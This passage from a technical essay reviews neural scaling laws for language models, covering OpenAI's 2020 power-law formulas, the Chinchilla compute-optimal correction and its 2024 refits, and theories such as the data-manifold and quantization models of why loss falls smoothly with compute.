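| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5.1% lower | 9,100 times |
| Data, D, in tokens | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6.4% lower | 1,500 times |
| Compute, C, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3.4% lower | 1,000,000 times |

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, or 10^15 operations per second for a day. Each formula applies when the other inputs are plentiful. The compute formula also assumes that researchers choose the best model size for each compute budget.

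Power laws fitted the measurements much better than logarithms did. The models were trained on pages linked from Reddit, but their loss on other text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with their loss on those pages, so the trend was not limited to the training source.

At a fixed number of parameters, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more than its shape. LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there was more earlier text to use.

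### How much ten times the compute buys

Of these results, only the compute formula directly shows how much added hardware lowers the loss, because the Baidu team varied data and the MIT team varied data and model size. Its exponent is 0.05, as in the earlier example, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or a little over a million.

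At one petaflop-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats, so the model assigns the right token an average probability of about 7% (a geometric mean, because the loss is an average of logarithms). At ten petaflop-days, the loss is 2.37 nats and the probability is 9.4%. At a hundred, they are 2.11 nats and 12.1%. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 11% and raises the average probability by about 30%, but neither percentage measures how much more the model can do.

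The figure of a million is also sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues first measured the compute curve with a fixed batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between parameter updates, and got an exponent of 0.057. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute. But large batches waste compute early in training, when a small sample is enough to show which way to adjust the parameters. After correcting for this, the researchers got 0.050 and recommended that value for predictions.

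In practice, halving the loss may be impossible from some starting points. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so its predicted loss falls toward zero as compute grows, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss on real text has a minimum above zero. They saw no sign that their models were approaching that minimum. If it were 1 nat, going from one to ten petaflop-days would cut the removable part of the loss by 17%, from 1.66 to 1.37 nats. The models would then be approaching the best possible prediction faster than the 11% drop in total loss suggests.

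### How to divide a larger budget

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73, while the amount of training text grew only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times as large and train on about twice as much text. They advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger, and stopping training while the loss was still about 10% above the value where it would level off. A DeepMind team substantially revised this advice in 2022.

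The reasoning was that large models reach a given loss after fewer training steps and fewer examples, so a large model stopped early can outperform a small one trained to convergence. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this approach would reach the same loss as the usual practice with 65% less compute, using a model 2.7 times as large and about one-eighth as many training steps. The exact size was not critical, since a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most about 20% more compute.

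OpenAI's advice looked quite different from Baidu's results. In the Baidu experiments, the best size for a word-predicting model doubled when the amount of data grew about 2.7 times. Under the OpenAI rule, doubling the model requires only about 1.3 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement, which arises partly because Baidu looked for the best model for a given dataset, while OpenAI looked for the best use of a given amount of compute.

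### Where the formulas should break down

The OpenAI formulas contradict one another at large scales. If compute is allocated as OpenAI recommended, the amount of training data grows slowly, and the data formula sets a minimum loss for each amount of data. The compute formula eventually predicts a loss below that minimum. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the two predictions meet at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7 nats. The location of this point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction because it is sensitive to small changes in the exponents.

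They concluded that their formulas must fail at or before that point. They also conjectured that 1.7 nats might be roughly the irreducible loss of natural language, which a model would reach once it had extracted all the reliable information in the text. If so, a model at 2.37 nats can never halve its loss, because half would be about 1.18, which is below 1.7.

Kaplan and colleagues list further caveats in an appendix. They had no solid theory for any of the laws, so it was hard to know when to trust the laws. The formula that combines model size and data fitted poorly for the smallest datasets. Their estimate of compute left out some of the computation needed to process long passages, and they may have failed to tune a setting that affects scaling. They had not experimented with regularization, a family of techniques that keep a model from memorizing its training data, and thought better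 methods might change the results.

### GPT-3 and later language models

The first large test of the compute formula came within months. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight Transformers with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest was GPT-3. They tracked the loss of these models and six much smaller ones throughout training, then plotted the lowest loss that any model reached with each amount of compute. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

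OpenAI also followed the earlier analysis's advice on model size. Brown and colleagues wrote that it led them to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. One of their models, with about 3 billion parameters, took roughly as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gives the exponent for the GPT-3 compute curve as 0.048, close to the earlier 0.050. With this exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times the compute. For the roughly 3,600 petaflop-days used to train GPT-3, the earlier formula gives a loss of 1.76 nats and the new one gives 1.73, though the models were trained on different mixtures of text, so the match is only approximate. GPT-3 extended the curve a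 long way but did not reach the 10,000 petaflop-days at which the curve was predicted to break down.

Results for DeepMind's language model Gopher were less regular. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) plots loss against parameters on several collections of text. Models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lie close to a power law, but the much larger Gopher departs noticeably from it. The power law seems to hold for a collection of books but is far off for a set of summaries. DeepMind's researchers could not tell whether they had trained Gopher for too short a time or the power law itself was failing. The curves show the effect of model size at a limited amount of training, so they do not directly contradict the compute curve.

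Newer experiments still show the basic pattern. For *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models of several sizes at each compute budget and kept the best. For models that predict one token after another, both the lowest loss and the best model size followed approximate power laws. The fitted numbers are less stable. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the formula relating loss to compute can change with the range of compute and the set of training runs that researchers include.

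### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues tested whether the pattern held beyond language. They trained Transformers to predict compressed video one code at a time, images one color value at a time, and answers to mathematics problems one character at a time. For these kinds of data, they could estimate the irreducible loss and fit a power law to the remaining loss.

| Data | Irreducible loss, nats per token | Compute exponent | Fall in removable loss with ten times the compute |
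|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% |

These exponents are not directly comparable with the 0.048 for language, because that figure describes the whole loss. Even with the GPT-3 data, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the irreducible loss of text. They found that the best model size grew as compute to the power of about 0.7 for every kind of data, and they repeated the advice to use extra compute mostly to make models larger.

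On 8 × 8 pixel images, the smallest tested, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of the estimated minimum loss of 602 nats per image, and the loss above that minimum kept following a power law down to that level. By the fitted formulas, coming within one nat of the minimum would take about 1,900 petaflop-days at 8 × 8, but 17 billion at 16 × 16 and 2.7 × 10^26 at 32 × 32, both far out of reach. Henighan and colleagues did not think practical tasks would require such perfect predictions.

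The researchers took models trained to predict 32 × 32 images and trained them further to name the objects in photographs. The classification loss kept falling as a power of model size, even among models so large that their loss on predicting images had nearly leveled off. The last small reductions in prediction loss apparently came from learning information that helped to tell one object from another.

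The mathematics experiment produced a less encouraging result for model size. A program generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other subjects at adjustable levels of difficulty. The models trained on levels 3 to 10, and the researchers tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they did better at the training levels. Models of different sizes that performed equally well at those levels also performed about equally well above them.

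## The DeepMind correction of 2022 and its replications

In the two years after OpenAI advised spending most extra compute on larger models, companies built much larger models but trained them on about the same amount of text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind examined whether this was the best use of the compute. They concluded that these models were much too large for their compute budgets and had been trained on too little text.

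The team trained over 400 Transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It then used three methods to estimate how the best model size and amount of training text grow with compute.

### Three estimates of the best model size

One method used whole training curves. The researchers trained models of each size for four lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest, and tracked the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's size and the number of tokens it had been trained on.

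In another method, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes and gave the smaller ones more text, so that every run used the same compute. Plotted against model size, the final losses for each budget form a U-shaped curve, because a very small model has too little capacity and a very large one is trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve and took the model size at its lowest point as the best size for that budget.

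They also fitted a single formula for loss to the final results of all these runs, and calculated the best size from the formula.

| Estimate | Size grows as compute to the power | Text grows as compute to the power | Size and text for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times and 3.2 times |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times and 3.2 times |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times and 3.5 times |
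| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.5 times and 1.8 times |

All three methods indicate that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally. The researchers repeated the fixed-budget method on two other datasets and got size exponents of 0.50 for a collection of web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with OpenAI partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually during training, and a run that stops before the rate has come down ends with a higher loss. OpenAI used one schedule for every model, planned for about 130 billion tokens, and treated the loss partway through a run as the loss of a shorter run. Those losses were higher than the same models would have reached on a schedule matched to the shorter run. In DeepMind's own tests, a schedule more than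 25% longer than the run clearly worsened the result.

DeepMind's researchers also attributed the difference from OpenAI's results partly to model size. Many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. The curve of lowest loss against compute bends slightly, so lines fitted to small models and to large ones give different forecasts. If the bend continues, the 2022 rule also overestimates the best size for the largest models.

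### Chinchilla against Gopher

The researchers first compared the two rules at a training budget of 10^21 operations. OpenAI's rule gave a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, trained on roughly 35 billion tokens. DeepMind's gave a model of about 2.8 billion parameters, which left enough compute for about 60 billion tokens. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

The large test used the same compute budget as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. The estimates put the best model size for that budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, named Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much training text.

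| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions with five examples given | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA, common sense about objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |

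Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that level in March 2022. It also needs only about a quarter of Gopher's compute per token, because it has a quarter of the parameters.

Chinchilla's lead may not come entirely from the new split between parameters and text. DeepMind had also changed the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. These changes clearly helped in a separate test on a model with 680 million parameters. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which may have included more of the test passages, so the researchers gave less weight to its better text prediction. DeepMind trained each of the two large models only once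 and trained no intermediate models. The comparison at 10^21 operations is much smaller but better isolates the effect of the split.

### The formula and its floor

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has the same general shape as the one from MIT:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A / N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

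For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest under the same condition that the MIT team found:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

N^α and D^β must therefore grow in proportion as the budget C rises. Since C is about 6ND, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either back into its own term gives C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so both kinds of extra loss shrink at the same rate:

L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

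*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) inverts the scaling law to show that the compute needed to reach a target loss grows as (target − E)^(−1/γ), where E is the loss that remains however much compute is used. With γ at 0.155, the value from DeepMind's constants, halving the loss above E takes 88 times the compute.

Those constants contained errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization, recovered 245 of the training runs from a published graph. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss, to within about 0.01 nats, from the dot's color. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of these runs, leaving out five whose models were trained on very little text for their size.

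The published constants fitted these runs badly, mostly because DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the loss from limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest of the poor fit arose because the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and therefore stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed. Stopping early also produced a far too narrow range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs to justify.

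The table uses the unrounded DeepMind constants. Everything below β follows from the formula.

| | DeepMind, 2022 | Refitted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E, in nats | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Fall in loss above E with ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the loss above E | 88 times | 49 times |
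| Loss at 10^23 operations | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| Loss at 10^24 operations | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| Fall in total loss between them | 4.5% | 3.6% |

Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the removable loss, but only about 4% of the total loss at this scale. The two sets of constants give fairly similar rates but differ more on how much removable loss remains, because their estimates of E are 0.12 nats apart and the removable loss at 10^24 operations is only 0.14 to 0.21 nats. Including the five omitted runs raises E further, to 1.89.

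The new exponent is about three times OpenAI's 0.05, but the return to hardware did not triple, because the new exponent applies only to the loss above a floor, while OpenAI's applies to the whole loss. From one to ten petaflop-days, total loss falls 10% under the refitted formula and 11% under OpenAI's. From 1,000 to 10,000 petaflop-days, it falls 3.6% under the refitted formula and still 11% under OpenAI's, which has no floor. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) simulated DeepMind's loss curves at OpenAI's model sizes, fitted a power law without a floor, and got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 0.057 that OpenAI first measured.

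The refit also resolved a contradiction within DeepMind's results. DeepMind's original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but its training-curve and fixed-budget methods both supported the ratio of 20 used to train Chinchilla. The refitted constants also give about 20. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40.

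In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that DeepMind's parameter counts did not match the network dimensions it reported. Three interpretations of the counts differ by up to 15.2%, but all give similar constants and an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

The researchers then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio still held steady as compute grew. Raising or lowering every count by up to 40 million had a larger effect, because the smallest model had only 42 million parameters. These shifts produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48, and with β at 0.366, ten times the compute would then remove 26% to 38% of the loss above E. Inconsistent parameter counts for small models can therefore distort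 the measured return to hardware.

### Why OpenAI's estimate was different

Pearce and Song showed that OpenAI's decision to leave the token tables out of its parameter counts can explain most of the disagreement. The tables make up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but only a tiny share in a very large model. As models grow, the count without the tables therefore rises faster than the full count, which makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

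"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" (Pearce and Song, 2024) applies OpenAI's way of counting parameters, which leaves out the embedding tables, to DeepMind's formula. Over OpenAI's range of model sizes, optimal model size then grows with training compute raised to a power of 0.74 to 0.78. The paper also reports an experiment with five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when the embedding tables were counted and 0.74 when they were not.

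In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested the explanations on a larger scale, with over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced OpenAI's setup and corrected it one step at a time. OpenAI had found a raw exponent of 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 to account for batch size. The table shows the results for one of the two text datasets, and the results for the other were similar.

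| Setup | Size exponent | Growth in best size for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Also counting the network's last layer | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to the run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tuning batch size and other settings, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

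The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for each token, and leaving it out understates the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate rises to its full value. OpenAI's warmup was so long that it took up most or all of the optimal training time for small models.

These results contradict DeepMind's account of the learning rate. Matching the schedule to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 without decay. Decay still lowers the loss, especially at larger budgets, but it is not the main reason the two laboratories disagreed.

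The experiments by Porian and colleagues also show how careless training can make added hardware look more useful than it is. Shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets, but barely changed it at larger ones. When small models are trained badly, part of the improvement from a larger budget could have come from better settings instead. In OpenAI's case, this error happened to offset the undercounting of compute, so the uncorrected and fully corrected loss curves nearly coincide.

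Their own fit, which includes a loss floor, gives a compute exponent of about 0.1. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes 21% of the loss above the floor, compared with 30% to 34% under the DeepMind formula. However, their models were much smaller than DeepMind's, so their losses were too far above the floor to estimate it precisely.

### Tests on later and larger models

Recent work supports including an irreducible loss, or floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports tests on other public models in which a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low at 12 billion parameters. Adding a floor cut the error on the larger models from about 22% to 6% in one group and 10% in another.

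*Skaling* (2026) compares the DeepMind formula with a rival in which the effects of model size and data interact. When the researchers fitted both formulas to a full grid of smaller runs, the errors on the most distant held-out runs were nearly equal. When they fitted them to a sparser, L-shaped selection, the DeepMind formula's error was about six times as large. The held-out runs have up to 25 billion parameters and 453 billion tokens. Even a run at both limits would use only about 7 × 10^22 operations, roughly an eighth of Chinchilla's compute, so the comparison does not test the formulas at the frontier.

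Forecasts from much smaller models are hard to trust. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to models that read the same text repeatedly, fits it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, and predicts the loss of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, which the researchers considered a clean transfer. At Chinchilla's scale, an error that large would be twice the reduction in loss expected from ten times the compute.

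*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further a forecast extends beyond the measured runs, and that a change in the data or the optimizer can alter the curve itself. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says that the promise of predicting large runs from small ones "proved difficult to keep", and cites a survey that found many published estimates hard to reproduce.

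Formulas fitted only to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters also predict runs at other ratios poorly, according to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026). The average R² was 0.78 for the DeepMind formula and 0.50 for OpenAI's. This matters because developers often train smaller models, which cost less to run, on far more text than the compute-optimal amount.

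Up to roughly Chinchilla's scale, there is good evidence that loss falls smoothly toward a floor. None of these tests establishes that the same constants hold at the amounts of compute used to train current frontier models.

### What the better split was worth

Under the formula with the refitted constants, a run that balanced model size and training data well would reach Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute, or about a third with the original constants. DeepMind's correction was therefore worth roughly as much as doubling or tripling the hardware.

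A poor rule for splitting compute wastes more as compute grows. Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla and uses ten times the compute. By the refitted formula, following OpenAI's rule would remove 33% of the removable loss, and the best split would remove 34%. With a thousand times the compute, the figures are 67% and 71%, and the developer following OpenAI's rule would have wasted about half of the compute budget.

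Any estimate of the return to hardware holds only for a fixed training method, which includes the rule for dividing compute between model size and text, the learning-rate schedule, the warmup and the optimizer. OpenAI and DeepMind each measured the return under their own training methods, so neither curve is a fixed property of computers or of language. Hoffmann and colleagues hoped that future methods would raise the exponents α and β. If both reached 0.5, ten times the compute would remove 44% of the removable loss.

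The same number of operations can also require very different amounts of hardware. Lu distinguishes the calculations a model needs from the energy and time they take, which depend on the chips, numerical precision and software. Improving any of these raises the return on a data center even if the loss curve does not change.

DeepMind's rule also made the supply of text a tighter constraint. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. The refitted formula implies that if a developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and made a single pass through them, increasing model size could remove at most about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

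## Theory: why loss falls smoothly and why it does not measure ability

OpenAI and DeepMind fitted their formulas to measurements without an accepted theory of why loss should follow a power law. Theorists have since proposed several mechanisms. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems in AI safety, lists at least three distinct explanations and describes the causes as poorly understood.

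The exponent is easy to explain for a small network trained on far more data than it needs. Chance differences between training sets still shift the network's predictions slightly, and the variance of those shifts is proportional to 1/D, where D is the amount of data. The loss therefore approaches the limit for that network with an exponent of 1, so ten times the data removes 90% of the loss above the limit. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, confirmed this exponent for networks of about 1,000 parameters, across several designs and datasets. Language models improve far more slowly, so something else must set their exponents.

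### Dividing a surface into smaller regions

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed a geometric explanation. A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but photographs of one face that differ only in head angle and lighting brightness vary in just a few ways. They lie on a surface with few dimensions inside the much larger space of possible images. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network learns such a d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold.

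The network divides the surface into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. With N parameters, it can fit about N regions. If each region has width s, then N is proportional to s^(−d), so halving the width takes 2^d times as many parameters. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and a straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². The loss grows as the square of that error:

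loss above the floor ∝ s^4 ∝ N^(−4/d)

The scaling exponent is therefore 4/d. On a surface with 4 dimensions, multiplying the parameters by 16 divides the removable loss by 16. On a surface with 50 dimensions, the same reduction requires multiplying the parameters by 2^50, or about 10^15.

This would explain why power laws last so long, since with many dimensions even an enormous increase in parameters makes the regions only a little smaller. It would also explain why new network designs lowered the curve in Baidu's experiments without making it steeper. The dimension depends mainly on the data and the task, which stay the same when the design changes.

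Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula with a teacher, a randomly set network that generated data from 2 to 19 inputs. They trained students of many sizes to imitate it. They got the exponent α from the students' losses and measured the dimension separately, from distances between neighboring points in the students' last layer. A point's second-nearest neighbor tends to be much farther away than its nearest when there are few dimensions, and almost equally far when there are many. The dimension was close to 4/α. In a harder test, the teacher added together two functions of three inputs each. The surface then had about six dimensions, but the exponent matched three dimensions, as the theory predicts for a network that learns the two functions separately.

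The results on real data are mixed. The formula worked well for a simple classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument from parameters to data. They again found 4/d in experiments with teachers and students, but the relationship was less clear on standard image collections. They also found that merging image categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. This supports the idea that the exponent comes from the input data.

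For language, the formula underestimates how quickly loss falls as models grow. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in the last layer of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. This does not refute their argument, which sets only a minimum for the exponent because a network can learn faster if the data has simple structure. But a forecaster who measured 90 dimensions and applied the formula would have expected doubling the parameters to lower the loss by 3%, when it actually lowered it by 5%.

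The theory describes only the loss above the floor, so it is fairer to take the exponent from a formula with a floor, and doing so makes the mismatch larger. Epoch AI's refit of DeepMind's formula has a model-size exponent of 0.348, which implies only 11 or 12 dimensions. Text may not have a single dimension, since Sharma and Kaplan measured about 7 for the tokens of one passage.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

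In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assumed instead that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. One quantum might be a fact and another the ability to continue a sequence of numbers.

Suppose the skills are ranked by how often they help to predict a token, and the kth most common helps on a share of tokens

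p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that uses it. A network that has learned the n most common skills still pays the extra loss on tokens that need the others. The combined share of those tokens is

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ n^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the parameter count, N, and the removable loss falls as N^(−α). The model learns each skill suddenly, but the loss averages over so many skills that its curve looks smooth.

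If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, it needs more data to learn rarer skills. The model then predicts an exponent for data of α/(α + 1), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset that met these assumptions. It had 500 tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. Networks learned each task abruptly above a certain size or amount of data, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents differed somewhat from the predictions, partly because the networks learned rare tasks faster than assumed in the theory.

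They then looked for quanta in Pythia, a family of public language models. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped tokens that would change its parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. Given the model-size exponent of 0.083, a plot of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24.

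Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible, but the test is weak. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to an exponent of 0.24, and ten times the parameters would then remove 42% of the removable loss instead of 17%. The refitted DeepMind exponent of 0.348 implies a slope of −1.35, also within the margin. On the artificial dataset, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

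The model's prediction about data fits the measurements less well. Given OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 for parameters, it predicts 0.071 for data, but OpenAI measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues thought the published exponents were too messy to settle the question, though DeepMind's were slightly closer to their prediction than to equal exponents for data and parameters. Epoch AI's refit of DeepMind's data no longer supports the prediction, because it gives a data exponent of 0.366 where the model predicts 0.258.

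*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the quantization model predicts the model-size exponent well but usually underestimates the training-step exponent. It proposes a "Domino" model, which predicts that the two exponents are equal and seems closer to published results.

The assumption that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces is also uncertain. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved gradually at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues could explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but they acknowledged that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. However, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports sudden improvements in language models that are hidden in the average loss but appear when the loss is separated by groups of examples.

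### From the statistics of text to the exponent

The quantization model derives a power law in the loss by assuming one in the data. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from known regularities of text, beginning with Zipf's law. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. The paper does not explain why the unpredictability of text should follow a power law.

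In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated a scaling exponent from two measurable properties of text. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more earlier text is available.

If tokens n places apart have a link of strength n^(−β), a model can learn to use the link only if it stands out from the random noise in the training text. In P tokens of text, that noise is about 1/√P, so the model can use links out to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If knowing the last n tokens leaves removable uncertainty of n^(−γ), then

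loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents closely matched the learning curves of two types of language model trained on those texts, with no constants adjusted to improve the fit. However, they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because counting every long sequence of tokens is impossible. The theory covers only the case where data is the limiting input, and the datasets were small.

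In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by random links. Neither the walks nor the links contained a power law, but the loss followed one, with exponents of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data. These exponents are far above those for language, so the structure of text could still explain why language models improve slowly. When the researchers trained models on progressively simplified text, the exponent for parameters changed steadily.

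*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) traces the power law to the way networks store information. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. For a broad range of feature frequencies, this interference falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, and four families of public models matched this prediction. If depth increases in step with width, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of width. This gives an exponent of about 0.33 for loss against parameter count, close to DeepMind's 0.34.

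Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to the causal account that Yudkowsky wanted, because they predict an exponent from other measurements and say where the prediction should fail, such as in shallow networks. Rival theories derive the same curve from very different mechanisms, so a good fit cannot show which is right. All of these theories predict loss, and even a complete theory of the exponent would not establish how much more a model with lower loss can do.

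### What an average over tokens leaves out

Loss should have some connection to ability, because predicting the next line of a conversation between two physicists takes some knowledge of physics, and continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic. But loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them take less knowledge or skill to predict.

When Michaud and colleagues examined about 10 million tokens, losses near zero were by far the most common. These easy tokens added little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which means the model gave them a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. Predicting some of those tokens takes knowledge that a better model would have, while others are nearly impossible to guess.

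Unpredictable tokens make percentage changes in loss misleading. Suppose a better model lowers the loss on a test from 2.0 to 1.9 nats, a fall of 5%. If the testers then mix in an equal number of random digits, on which both models average the minimum possible loss of 2.3 nats, the same two models score 2.15 and 2.10, a fall of only 2.3%.

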